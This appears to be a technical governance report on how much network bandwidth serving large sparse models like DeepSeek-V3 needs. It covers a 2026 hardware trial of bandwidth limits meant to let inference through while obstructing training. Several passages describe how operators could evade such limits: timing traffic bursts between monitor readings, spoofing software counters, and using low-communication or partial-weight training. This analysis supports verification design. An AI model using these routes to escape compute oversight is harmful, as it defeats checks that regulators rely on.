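*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which analyses a similar model on 16 H20 chips, also finds that skipping unused experts reduces the reading by only about 13% at this batch size.

Spreading the experts also frees memory and shortens the wait for each token. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, which take up 44 MB at one byte per number. Together, the experts contain all but about 15 billion of the model's weights. In the following table, each chip is assumed to hold its share of the routed experts, one copy of the shared expert and the remaining 15 GB of weights. The calculations use the H100's memory speed of 3.35 TB per second and leave out extra copies of busy experts in the smaller groups.

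| H800s in a replica | Expert weights per chip | Time to read them once | Memory left per chip for KV caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84 GB | Does not fit in 80 GB | None |
| 16 | 43 GB | 13 milliseconds | 22 GB |
| 144 | 8 GB | 2 milliseconds | 58 GB |

The figure in the last column limits how many users a chip can serve at once. In the company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the model's KV cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. The average cache in DeepSeek's service held 4,989 tokens, or 350 MB. On these assumptions, a chip in the 16-chip replica has room for about 60 such conversations, and one in the 144-chip replica about 160. As a replica grows, the number of users it can serve therefore rises faster than its number of chips, so each expert has more tokens to process.

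Prefill gains less from a large group because a single prompt can supply thousands of tokens at once. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulated DeepSeek-R1 on 144 chips, arranged as four groups of 36, two of 72 or one of 144, with the same total batch. Decode throughput was higher in the larger groups, while prefill generally did better in the smaller ones. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, also note that prefill can be faster overall on fewer chips because the chips spend less time communicating.

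### Traffic inside a decode unit

In each sparse layer, the token's vector travels to the eight selected experts at one byte per number, because DeepSeek compresses it for this trip, and each expert's result returns at two bytes per number. The traffic per generated token is therefore

8 experts × 7,168 numbers × (1 + 2) bytes × 58 layers = 10 MB

At 1,850 tokens per second, each chip sends about 18 GB per second and receives the same amount. The 144 chips of a decode unit together send about 2.7 TB per second. Each finished token leaves the unit as about two bytes.

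This estimate is slightly high for the tokens that users receive, because some of the selected experts sit on the same chip or in the same server as the request. Only eight of the 144 chips share a server, so with even routing about 6% of the messages would stay inside it. Any draft tokens that the model generated and then rejected would add some traffic.

Prefill can save much more network traffic. DeepSeek's routing sends each token to experts in at most four servers. If a server holds several of those experts, the sending chip transmits the vector there only once over the network, and NVLink distributes the copies. Each prefill chip processed about 4,000 new tokens per second, excluding those whose KV caches DeepSeek had kept from earlier requests. Without any savings, the formula above gives 40 GB per second per chip. If at most three copies leave the server and results are combined before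 they return, the network traffic falls to about 15 GB per second.

In the first section's example, Llama 3 70B on eight chips produced 4.6 MB of traffic per token, about half as much as DeepSeek-V3. But those eight chips were in one server and communicated over NVLink. DeepSeek's decode traffic crossed the ordinary cluster network, where each chip had a 400-gigabit card that could carry 50 GB per second each way. At 18 GB per second, that traffic used more than a third of the card's capacity.

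For decode, DeepSeek sent all expert traffic between chips through the network cards instead of NVLink, even when the chips were in the same server. Zhao and colleagues explain that forwarding data between NVLink and the network occupies some of a chip's cores. In training, DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 cores for communication. The network cards can transfer data without occupying the cores.

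The chips would waste a lot of time if they waited for every message, so DeepSeek splits each batch in half. While one half's vectors travel to the experts and back, the chips do calculations for the other half, then the halves swap. This hides much of the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of data sent between chips.

KV caches also have to move from the prefill units to the decode units. If every input token's cache were transferred, the 7 million input tokens per second would produce about 495 GB per second of traffic across the whole service, or 68 GB per second into each decode unit. The traffic into each decode unit would be about a fortieth of the expert traffic inside it. With caches as large as those of Llama 3.1 405B, the transfer traffic would be about seven times as large.

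### How link speed limits answer speed

Zhao and colleagues calculate the fastest speed at which DeepSeek-V3 could answer if only the links held it back. They assume one expert per chip and 32 tokens on each chip at a time. Including the shared expert, each token travels to nine experts, and they round the vector's length to 7,000. On a 400-gigabit network, one layer's exchange takes

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB per second = 121 microseconds

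Two half-batches take turns, so this time counts twice in each of the 61 layers. One token therefore takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. Each chip in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, can send 900 GB per second to the others. At that bandwidth, the same calculation gives 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

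Nobody had confirmed the higher figure by experiment, and real services are slower because computation also takes time. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, about a third of the limit for the slower network. The estimate still explains why companies that serve models want faster links. Reasoning models write so much before they answer that each extra millisecond per token can add many seconds to a user's wait. Zhao and colleagues also mention reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate many sample answers during training.

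### Racks, supernodes and open software

Other developers soon adopted DeepSeek's method. In May 2025, the developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, reproduced it on 96 H100s across 12 servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server with 2,000-token prompts, or about 2,800 per chip. vLLM also offers wide expert parallelism, and its users measured 2,200 tokens per second per chip on a cluster of H200s with 400-gigabit-class network cards, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. The increase came from software improvements, including alternating half-batches in decode.

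A month after the H100 test, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) gave early results for NVIDIA's 72-chip rack. Each chip produced 7,583 tokens per second during decode, 2.7 times as many as an H100. Faster links explain only part of this gain, since the rack's Blackwell chips also do more than twice as much arithmetic per second.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of the company's Ascend 910 chips in 16 racks. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) state in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within a server. They add that Huawei wanted the system to speed up both training and inference, and began designing it before large sparse models became common.

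For DeepSeek-R1, Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow used 160 chips per decode unit and 16 per prefill unit. Each Ascend chip has two dies, so a decode unit had 320 dies with one expert each, much like DeepSeek's original design. The messages were nearly the same size as DeepSeek's, at 7.5 KB to an expert and 14 KB back, which again gives about 10 MB per token for eight experts.

Each decode chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, with 49 milliseconds between a user's tokens. That throughput was only slightly higher than DeepSeek had reported for its H800s on a 400-gigabit network. Huawei's system had a larger advantage relative to arithmetic capacity, producing 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second, compared with 0.93 for DeepSeek's. The comparison comes from Huawei's own team, and DeepSeek's figure reflects a day of real traffic rather than a controlled test.

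Alternating half-batches, which hides time spent waiting for communication, raised decode throughput by 6% to 9% in Zuo and colleagues' tests on Huawei's system. They cite a 35% gain for SGLang on H100s and attribute the difference to the shorter communication delays over Huawei's fast links, which left less waiting time to hide. An operator with an ordinary network can therefore recover much of the lost time through better software.

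Faster answers take more chip time, even on fast links. When Zuo and colleagues required a new token every 15 milliseconds, each chip could handle only eight requests at a time instead of 96. Throughput fell to 538 tokens per second per chip, so each token needed more than three and a half times as much chip time.

| System | Links between servers | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
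| DeepSeek, H800, decode units of 144 | 400-gigabit network | 1,850 |
| SGLang, 96 H100s | Cluster network | 2,800 |
| vLLM, H200 | Cluster network | 2,200 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910, decode unit of 160 | Nearly as fast as inside a server | 1,943 |
| SGLang, GB200 rack of 72 | As fast as inside a server | 7,583 |

These systems used different chips, prompt lengths and software, so the differences between the rows do not measure the benefit of faster links or larger groups. The rows do show that operators obtained good throughput from wide groups on ordinary data-centre networks. Rack-scale systems make wide serving easier and can make it faster, but DeepSeek did not use them.

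Models and racks have both continued to grow. In June 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) compared systems running DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights. These included NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, and hardware from AMD and Huawei. The paper reported that performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days, so results from the first days after a model's release may reflect unfinished software more than the hardware. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs these benchmarks, announced in its *InferenceX Articles* that results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and AMD's 72-chip MI455X system would follow.

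### The same models on one server

A large sparse model does not need a hundred chips. Zhao and colleagues report that the program KTransformers lets the complete DeepSeek-V3 run on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card. The server generates nearly 20 tokens per second, almost the speed that DeepSeek's own users received from a unit of 144 chips.

Sparsity helps in this case because a lone request needs only eight of the 256 routed experts in each layer. The server must store all 671 billion weights, most of them in ordinary memory rather than on the graphics card, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues also report that the smaller DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token, reaches nearly 20 tokens per second on a PC with a suitable AI chip, while dense models with 70 billion weights usually stay below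 ten.

A server with eight high-memory chips can do considerably more. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports experiments on DeepSeek-V3 using a server with eight H200s. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the server's 1,128 GB can hold the weights and about 450 GB of other data. If each chip again keeps its own copy of the non-expert weights, it has about 42 GB left for KV caches, enough for about 120 conversations of average length. DeepSeek's profile data has 128.

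Larger memories therefore remove one of DeepSeek's main reasons for using so many chips. But the experts still get smaller batches, and each chip must read 84 GB of expert weights per step instead of 8 GB. At the original H20's memory speed of 4 TB per second, that takes 21 milliseconds. An operator who promised users only 20 tokens per second could accept this, since a new token would be due every 50 milliseconds. At 100 tokens per second, the operator would have only 10 milliseconds per token and would need to spread the experts further, serve fewer users at a time or rely on draft tokens.

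Single servers could also run the larger models of 2026. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a server with eight 141 GB H20s that produced 271 tokens per second for a single request, compared with 384 for NVIDIA's much more powerful B300. If the Pro version is the model with 1.6 trillion weights, it fits in the H20 server's memory only at fewer than six bits per weight.

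The rate of 271 tokens per second is four times the limit that Zhao and colleagues calculated for a wide group on a 400-gigabit network. The two figures are for different models, and LMSYS used draft tokens, which the calculation leaves out. But a single request also produces little traffic, which can travel over NVLink within a server. One server can therefore answer a single user very quickly, although most of its arithmetic capacity then goes unused.

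### What serving requires and what makes it cheap

DeepSeek-V3's weights, without any KV caches, need nine H800s, five H200s or three of NVIDIA's Rubin chips at one byte per weight. At four bits per weight, two Rubin chips are enough. Operators have chosen far larger groups than this because they pay for chips by the hour and want as many tokens as possible from each one.

A large service can produce tokens much more cheaply than a single small server. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800. A decode chip producing 1,850 tokens per second then costs about $0.30 per million output tokens. The $10,000 server with a consumer graphics card would produce about 1.9 billion tokens running nonstop for three years, which comes to more than $5 per million tokens before electricity. Someone who wants to run the model privately may accept this, but a company that sells answers to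 millions of people could not compete at that price.

The difference between a good single server and a wide group is smaller, and it is harder to estimate because it depends on the chip as well as the size of the group. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20s with 96 GB of memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second from each server, about 710 per chip, with 4,096-token prompts. The per-chip rate is 38% of what DeepSeek obtained from an H800, although the H20 has only 15% of the H800's 8-bit arithmetic speed. Ant Group uses the H20 because it can get them in large numbers, so the most economical setup also depends on which chips a company can buy.

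Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, argues that one server may lack both the memory bandwidth and the memory space to serve enough users profitably. DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per weight, does not fit on a single server with 80 GB chips. Whether one server with 141 GB or more per chip is enough depends on how fast the answers have to be and how long the conversations are. Longer conversations take up more memory, so the server can handle fewer users each time it reads the weights.

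An efficient service does not need a particular number of chips either. DeepSeek reduced its decode unit from 320 chips to 144 within about three months of publishing the first figure. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model whose decode units have only 32 chips. Its designers put the attention part of each layer, which reads the KV caches, on different chips from the expert part. They can then choose the number and type of chips for each part separately, and collect tokens from many requests before passing them to the experts. They argue that very large groups of chips risk network congestion, and that long conversations overload the attention part of a system like DeepSeek's while its experts are idle.

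The smaller unit still needs a lot of communication. Attention and expert calculations alternate in every layer, so each token's vector has to travel from one set of chips to the other and back dozens of times before the model can produce the next token.

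## The 2026 hardware test of bandwidth limits

Scher and Thiergart derived their 2024 bandwidth limit from published figures and did not test it on chips. On 30 July 2026, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a hardware trial by Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Scher supervised the project, so the trial is not an independent check of his proposal.

The two researchers monitored traffic between two servers during training and inference, looking for a bandwidth limit that would prevent training but still allow inference. Training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. But every model they served fit inside one server, whereas DeepSeek had spread a single copy of a model over as many as 40 servers.

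### Two servers and one cable

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers, each with two A100 chips, from Microsoft's cloud. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers, carrying 12.5 GB per second each way. The chips within a server had no NVLink and communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB per second, roughly a tenth of an A100's one-way NVLink bandwidth.

The test included training runs for two language models, the dense Llama 3.1 8B and a small sparse model, Mixtral 3.7B. Both runs split the weights across all four chips, so each forward pass had to fetch weights from the other server, and each backward pass had to send gradients to it. The inference runs used Llama 2 70B to answer questions, Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 to generate five-second video clips.

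A small program on each server read counters of the data passing over Ethernet and PCIe, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. Most of the results are five-minute averages, so they don't show the bursts in training traffic, which last milliseconds and come close to the full speed of the link.

The trial also produced a draft procedure for inspections. The verifier proposes a limit and supplies the monitoring software. The prover installs the software and declares that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. The verifier then checks that the traffic between every pair of servers stayed below the limit.

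### What crossed the link

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 to 3 GB per second on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB per second |
| Proposed hard limit | 1 MB per second |

One of the charts shows a training average of only about 1 GB per second, which is still 100,000 times the text figure. Some of this traffic was weights, because neither server held a complete copy of the model. A run with a full copy on each server would, by the usual accounting, send about a third less data. The gap is too large for either correction to matter much.

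The proposed limit of 1 MB per second is eight times the 125 KB per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested. An ordinary training run of Llama 3.1 8B moved more than 10 TB between the servers, which would take about an hour and a half at 2 GB per second and almost four months at 1 MB per second. This slowdown is projected from traffic measured on an unrestricted link. The monitoring also detected a training run that used a low-communication method.

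Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit designed for text would rule out images and video. Video caused little difficulty in the trial, because the chips computed for a long time between bursts of output. Images came much closer to the limit, peaking at 70% of it with one request every two seconds, so doubling the rate would exceed it. At most four chips generated these images, and at the same rate per chip, 72 chips would peak at about 13 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend adjusting the limit to the number of requests and the size of the outputs.

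They also set an alert for any server that transfers more than 2 GB in an hour. Without this alert, a dishonest operator could time its bursts to fall between the monitor's readings, which are 15 seconds apart. The alert is also stricter than the hard limit, because 2 GB an hour averages 0.56 MB per second. A service that sent images at a steady 0.7 MB per second would stay under the hard limit but set off the alert after 48 minutes.

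### When the limit cuts through a replica

At 16 bits per weight, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB, which just fits in the 160 GB of memory in one server. The Ethernet counters therefore recorded requests, answers and background traffic, but not the data that the replica's two chips sent each other. One chart labels the inference "distributed", but 10 KB per second is too little traffic for a replica split between the servers, because it is less than one of the model's 16 KB activation vectors per second.

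The trial's own workload shows what a split would have done. Half a request per second with answers of about 500 words comes to roughly 330 tokens per second. Llama 2 70B has as many layers as Llama 3 70B and vectors of the same length, so the figures from the first section apply:

- With half the layers on each server, 32 KB per token would have crossed the cable, or nearly 11 MB per second.
- With tensor parallelism over all four chips, each server would have sent about 4 MB per token, or 1.3 GB per second.

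The first arrangement would have exceeded the limit about tenfold, and the second would have looked much like training. Both figures exclude prompt tokens, which would also have had to cross the cable.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin respond by putting the limit around the whole replica, however many chips it has. When they estimate the traffic of a large service, by "node" they mean a unit of 72 chips, not a single server. This works for traffic between replicas because the amount of data a replica sends its users depends on how many tokens it produces, not on how many chips share the work.

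The monitoring would have to change, though, because the counters add up all traffic on a network card, whatever its destination. In DeepSeek's decode units of 18 servers, the expert traffic used the same cards as the answers, so each server's counter would show about 140 GB per second even if the unit sent almost nothing outside. The verifier would have to measure traffic at the outer edge of the unit or record it by destination. Rack-scale systems make this easier when a replica fits in one rack, because its internal traffic can stay on NVLink.

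A related weakness of the draft procedure is that it lets an operator negotiate a higher limit if its inference needs unusually high traffic between servers. For a replica that spans several servers, the limit might have to rise to the level of training traffic, which would defeat its purpose. The two sides would instead have to agree on which servers make up a replica and exempt only the links among them.

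### How much a 72-chip unit needs

For a larger service, Sarbakysh and Moskvin take DeepSeek-R1 on 72 chips. They assume at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, based on SemiAnalysis's measurements, and two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second

This is 44% above their own limit. The highest decode speed in the previous section, 7,583 tokens per second per chip on a GB200 rack, gives 1.09 MB per second, which also exceeds it. A verifier therefore could not apply the same limit to a rack, but this does not refute the trial, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the 1 MB limit as specific to their models and cluster. Compressing each token to one bit, as Scher and Thiergart suggested, would reduce the first estimate to 90 KB per second.

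Two bytes per token is also optimistic for an ordinary service. At that size, the trial's 330 tokens per second would take up less than 1 KB per second. If the measured 10 KB per second came from the same request rate, most of it was other data, presumably prompts, message headers and background traffic.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for a similar mechanism, allows for such overhead. It considers a 72-chip GB200 rack serving a model with an estimated 6 trillion weights and reading up to 450,000 prompt tokens per second. The brief counts about four bytes of text per token, then triples the total to cover encryption, formatting and repeated messages. It recommends a far higher limit than the trial does, so that services that read many images can operate normally. These figures are rough, since the company has not yet tested the design and an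 AI system generated the appendix that contains them.

| Traffic of a 72-chip unit | MB per second |
|---|---|
| Text, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1.4 |
| Text prompts, Lucid Computing | 1.8, or 5 to 6 with overhead |
| Prompts with many images, Lucid Computing | 30 to 60 |
| Limit proposed after the trial | 1 |
| Limit recommended by Lucid Computing | 125 each way |

Even the highest limit in the table would greatly slow ordinary training. DeepSeek-R1's gradients take up 1.34 TB at 16 bits. Sending them once would take about 15 days at 1 MB per second and three hours at 125 MB per second, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a whole training step takes ten seconds. A verifier could therefore set the limit high enough to allow for images and overhead and still obstruct this kind of training, but the higher limit would protect less against training methods that exchange less data.

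### From software to hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their implementation "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover controls every reading. The software measured traffic only on the main Ethernet card and PCIe. A complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the separate networks operators use to manage their servers. Signed reports from secure hardware would make false readings harder to produce.

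They see the software mainly as a first step for companies that want to build confidence within one country, and expect installation to take a few person-weeks. Commercial operators already have some experience with bandwidth limits. Anthropic, for example, restricts outgoing traffic to make its models' weights harder to steal.

In 2026, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo successfully prototyped a bandwidth limiter for individual trays, the slide-in computers that make up a rack. This is a step towards enforcing bandwidth limits in hardware. The limiter uses data processing units (DPUs), programmable processors that handle a computer's network traffic separately from its main processor. NVIDIA builds a DPU into each compute tray of its Vera Rubin racks and states that the DPU controls all network traffic entering and leaving the tray. NVIDIA intends this DPU for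 cloud companies that manage their own racks, so a verifier would still need proof of what software it runs.

Limiting each tray's bandwidth suits a replica that fits in one rack, because the chips can still use NVLink at full speed. The limit would have to be very low, since a rack with 72 chips in 18 trays would need to send only an estimated 1.44 MB per second, or 80 KB per second from each tray. A limit of 1 MB per second per tray would let the rack send 18 MB per second. For a replica like DeepSeek's, whose experts communicate over the ordinary network, a limit on each server would also slow the replica's internal traffic. To avoid this, the DPU would have to allow fast traffic to approved partners, as with the partner lists proposed for the Fixed Set.

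A bandwidth limit cannot show which of two models a company is serving. For finer checks like this, researchers have proposed network taps, which copy the data on a link so that a verifier can later rerun some of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a verification scheme for rival states that relies on such taps.

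Taps on fast links are expensive. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of equipment that computes a hash of every packet on a link. A DPU's built-in accelerator reached about 162 gigabits per second, well short of the 400-gigabit target. A 32-core server processor kept up with a full 400-gigabit link when the packets were large, but a data centre might need one such server for every link. A bandwidth limit would make the task much easier. A link limited to 1 MB per second would carry at most 86 GB per day in each direction, which a verifier could store in full.

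### Training that the trial left out

Both training runs updated all of a model's weights. Developers can also adapt a model by training only a small fraction of its weights, which reduces the size of the gradients proportionally. If a developer trained 1% of the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, each replica would send 1.4 GB per exchange. At 1 MB per second, each exchange would take 23 minutes, compared with 39 hours for the full gradient. If the developer trained 0.1% of the weights, it would take just over two minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this method and leave open whether it could produce a dangerous model under the limit.

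They have a similar reservation about reinforcement learning. Like the training on generated text that Scher and Thiergart described, it consists mostly of inference, which the limit permits. They want further tests of whether developers could gain significant capabilities this way without exceeding the limit.

The trial also excluded small experiments, which use a significant share of AI companies' chips and may resemble neither full training runs nor ordinary services. The limit would not stop experiments that fit inside one unit, just as it would not stop training runs that small.

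## The proposals recalculated for a model served on hundreds of chips

The 2026 trial did not test a replica spread across many servers, the case most likely to break the assumption that inference needs little bandwidth between chips. DeepSeek-V3 is the best available test because the company published how it trained the model and how it serves it. Whether a proposal passes depends mostly on its boundary, the group of chips whose outside links it measures or slows.

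| Case | Boundary | Parts of the assumption it relied on | Effect of serving one model on dozens or hundreds of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, 2022 | One chip | None stated; sparing inference would have required little traffic inside a replica | Slows serving more than gradient exchange |
| Shavit, 2023 | One chip, to decide which chips to monitor | Replica size | More serving chips need monitoring; the log check still works |
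| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Data-centre network | None | Hardly any |
| Cloud records, 2024 | Server or cluster | Traffic between replicas | Totals per server mislead; records need destinations |
| Fixed Set, 2024 | Up to 256 chips in the US government's example | Replica size, traffic between replicas | Holds DeepSeek's 144-chip decode unit but not the earlier 320-chip one |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Pod of 128 chips | Replica size, traffic between replicas | Holds a 72-chip rack but neither DeepSeek unit; the limit is too low |
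| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | 16 H100s or their equivalent | None | Covers nearly all serving hardware, as before |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026 | One server in the trial, 72 chips in their estimate | Traffic between replicas; the trial also needed small replicas | A limit on each server cuts through the replica |

The four calculations below are original to this report and use published inputs. Unless otherwise stated, they assume H800 chips and the 2024 limit of 125 KB per second.

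### A limit on each chip or server

In Scher and Thiergart's example, a 128-chip replica of Llama 3.1 405B sent 131 GB of gradients per second, or about 1 GB per second per chip. A chip in DeepSeek's decode unit sends about 18 GB per second while producing 1,850 tokens per second. By this comparison, serving needs about 18 times as much bandwidth per chip as training. Capping every chip at 1 GB per second would barely affect the gradient exchange but would cut decode to about 100 tokens per second per chip.

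The comparison is unfair to serving, because it leaves out all training traffic except gradients. DeepSeek's own training run shows how much that matters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers and sent each token to at most four servers. Vectors travelled out at one byte per number and came back at two, in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. The network traffic per training token was therefore at most

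4 servers × 7,168 numbers × 6 bytes × 58 layers = 10 MB

The main training phase covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, traffic between chips is up to 15 GB per second per chip, compared with 18 GB per second in decode.

Training and serving the same model thus load a chip's network card about equally. A cloud company that recorded only total traffic would see up to 120 GB per second at each training server and about 140 GB per second at each decode server, so a regulator could not set a threshold that separates the two.

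### A limit between prefill and decode

DeepSeek-V3's KV cache takes up 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), or 70,272 bytes over all 61 layers. Even this small cache is far too large for the 2024 limit:

125,000 / 70,272 = 1.8 tokens per second

An average conversation in DeepSeek's service, with a cache of 350 MB, would take 47 minutes to pass from a prefill pod to a decode pod, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens would take 20 hours. The 2026 trial's limit of 1 MB per second would allow 14 tokens per second to pass, but each of DeepSeek's decode units may need a million per second.

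The pod must therefore hold both the prefill and the decode chips. DeepSeek's service kept about 95 servers busy with prefill and 131 with decode. At that ratio, a decode unit of 18 servers needs 13 servers for prefill, which makes 31 servers or 248 chips. This is nearly twice the size of Scher and Thiergart's pod and only just fits in a set of 256. DeepSeek builds its prefill units from four servers each, so the operator would have to choose between 240 chips, with slightly too little prefill, and 272.

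Under a bandwidth limit, each pod would also have to store the caches of its own earlier requests. A returning user's request would have to be sent to the same pod, or the user would have to wait while another pod reprocessed the conversation.

The operator could avoid transferring caches by running prefill and decode on the same chips, though this would be somewhat less efficient. Because caches travel only from prefill pods to decode pods, a verifier might also allow a fast link in that direction only, as with loading a model's weights.

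### What a pod could train by itself

Enlarging a pod for serving also enlarges what it can train without outside help. DeepSeek-V3's complete training took 2.788 million chip-hours. The 320-chip decode unit that DeepSeek first described could supply as many in

2,788,000 / 320 / 24 = 363 days

and the later 144-chip unit in 807 days. These figures assume that each chip would work as fast as it did in DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048.

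Memory would probably not prevent training on these chips. DeepSeek stored its master weights and gradients at 32 bits and two running averages for each weight at 16 bits each. With an 8-bit copy of the weights for the calculations, the total is about 13 bytes per weight, or 8.7 TB. The 320 chips have 25.6 TB of memory. The 144 chips have 11.5 TB, which leaves little room for the activations that training also has to store.

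DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude its earlier research and trial runs. A developer without a tested recipe would need more time, and all its failed attempts would have to run in the same pod. Newer hardware would help the developer. If a Blackwell chip trains twice as fast as an H800, a single 72-chip rack would need about as long as the 144-chip unit.

The next table compares pod sizes with two training runs. The larger run is 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. The smaller is DeepSeek-V3's main training phase, which took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, based on Zhao and colleagues' figure of about 250 billion operations per token.

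| H800s in the pod | What fits | Time to match DeepSeek-V3's training | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | As many chips as one rack | 4.4 years | 114 years |
| 128 | Scher and Thiergart's pod | 2.5 years | 64 years |
| 248 | A 144-chip decode unit and its share of prefill | 1.3 years | 33 years |
| 320 | DeepSeek's first decode unit, without prefill | 1 year | 26 years |

A regulator needs a pod size that is large enough to serve a model but too small to train a dangerous one. Whether such a size exists depends on which training runs count as dangerous. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, every pod size in the table is far too small to train a dangerous model. But if training a model like DeepSeek-V3 counts as dangerous, a pod that serves it the way DeepSeek does could also train such a model in about 16 months.

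The acceptable size would also change over time. Ansari reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a pod of fixed size falls further behind the largest runs. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and each generation of chips does more work per chip. A limit expressed in chips would therefore loosen by itself, and regulators would do better to express it in computing power.

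Serving has lately moved towards smaller groups, which makes the regulator's choice easier. In tests on 72-chip racks described by SemiAnalysis, operators spread DeepSeek-R1's experts over at most 32 chips for decode. For Kimi K2.5, another large sparse model, the widest group in the SemiAnalysis tests had 16 chips. A pod of 72 such chips could hold a 32-chip decode group and leave 40 chips for prefill. These are benchmarks, though, and a company with millions of users may choose differently.

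### A limit around the whole replica

When the boundary encloses the whole replica, only tokens have to cross it, and the question is how many. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1. At 17 bits per token, a pod of 128 chips would need

128 × 10,000 × 17 bits = 21.8 million bits, or 2.7 MB, per second

This is 22 times the limit of 125 KB per second. Scher and Thiergart's estimate came from a test in which each chip read only about 310 prompt tokens per second. Much of the increase comes from sparsity, because DeepSeek-R1 uses less than a tenth as many weights per token as Llama 3.1 405B.

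The assumed 10,000 tokens per second per chip is high but realistic. For DeepSeek-R1, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a peak of 2,965, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X* gives 8,175 on a newer AMD chip. Kimi K2.5 reached 12,587 on a rack. DeepSeek's older H800s came close in prefill, at 9,200, although Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* notes that this figure includes tokens whose caches DeepSeek already had.

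On the training side, exchanging DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 TB of gradients every ten seconds takes 134 GB per second in each direction, still about 49,000 times the token traffic. The margin becomes thin only with the 2024 allowance for training methods that need less communication, which divides the gradient traffic by 10,000:

13.4 MB per second / 2.7 MB per second = 5

In 2024 the same comparison gave a margin of about 150, enough for the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. With a margin of five, any limit that lets the pod serve at full speed slows such a run at most fivefold.

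The allowance of 10,000 therefore matters a great deal, and the evidence for it comes from small models. It is the product of two hundredfold savings, one from less frequent exchanges and one from smaller exchanges. Scher and Thiergart cite DiLoCo for the first, a method in which each replica trains alone for many steps before it shares its changes. On a model with 150 million weights, DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges performed about as well as ordinary training. In a later test with 1.1 billion weights, it did slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. For the second saving, they cite a method that compressed gradients by a factor of 117 without loss, but only in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They expect the two savings to combine and call the adjustment "rough and a large source of error".

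The 2026 trial tested only the first saving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, exchanging changes every 500 steps, and the data sent between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. At 1 MB per second, sending 100 GB would take 28 hours. A developer who also compressed the gradients a hundredfold would have only about 1 GB to send, which would take 17 minutes at the same rate.

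### Compression and shorter steps

The margin would widen again if the operator compressed tokens to one bit each, because the pod would then need 160 KB per second instead of 2.7 MB.

Shorter training steps also help the verifier, because the replicas must exchange gradients more often. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s took about 20 seconds to process each batch of about 63 million tokens. Sixteen pods of 128 chips would take the same time. With 128 pods, each batch would take about 2.5 seconds, and every pod would need eight times the bandwidth.

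| Training step | Gradient traffic after the 10,000-fold saving | Margin at 17 bits per token | Margin at one bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6.7 MB per second | 2.5 | 42 |
| 10 seconds | 13.4 MB per second | 5 | 84 |
| 2.5 seconds | 53.7 MB per second | 20 | 336 |

A developer could choose longer steps to get a thinner margin, but would then have to train on fewer chips or with larger batches. Using fewer chips slows the run, and the model usually learns less per token from very large batches.

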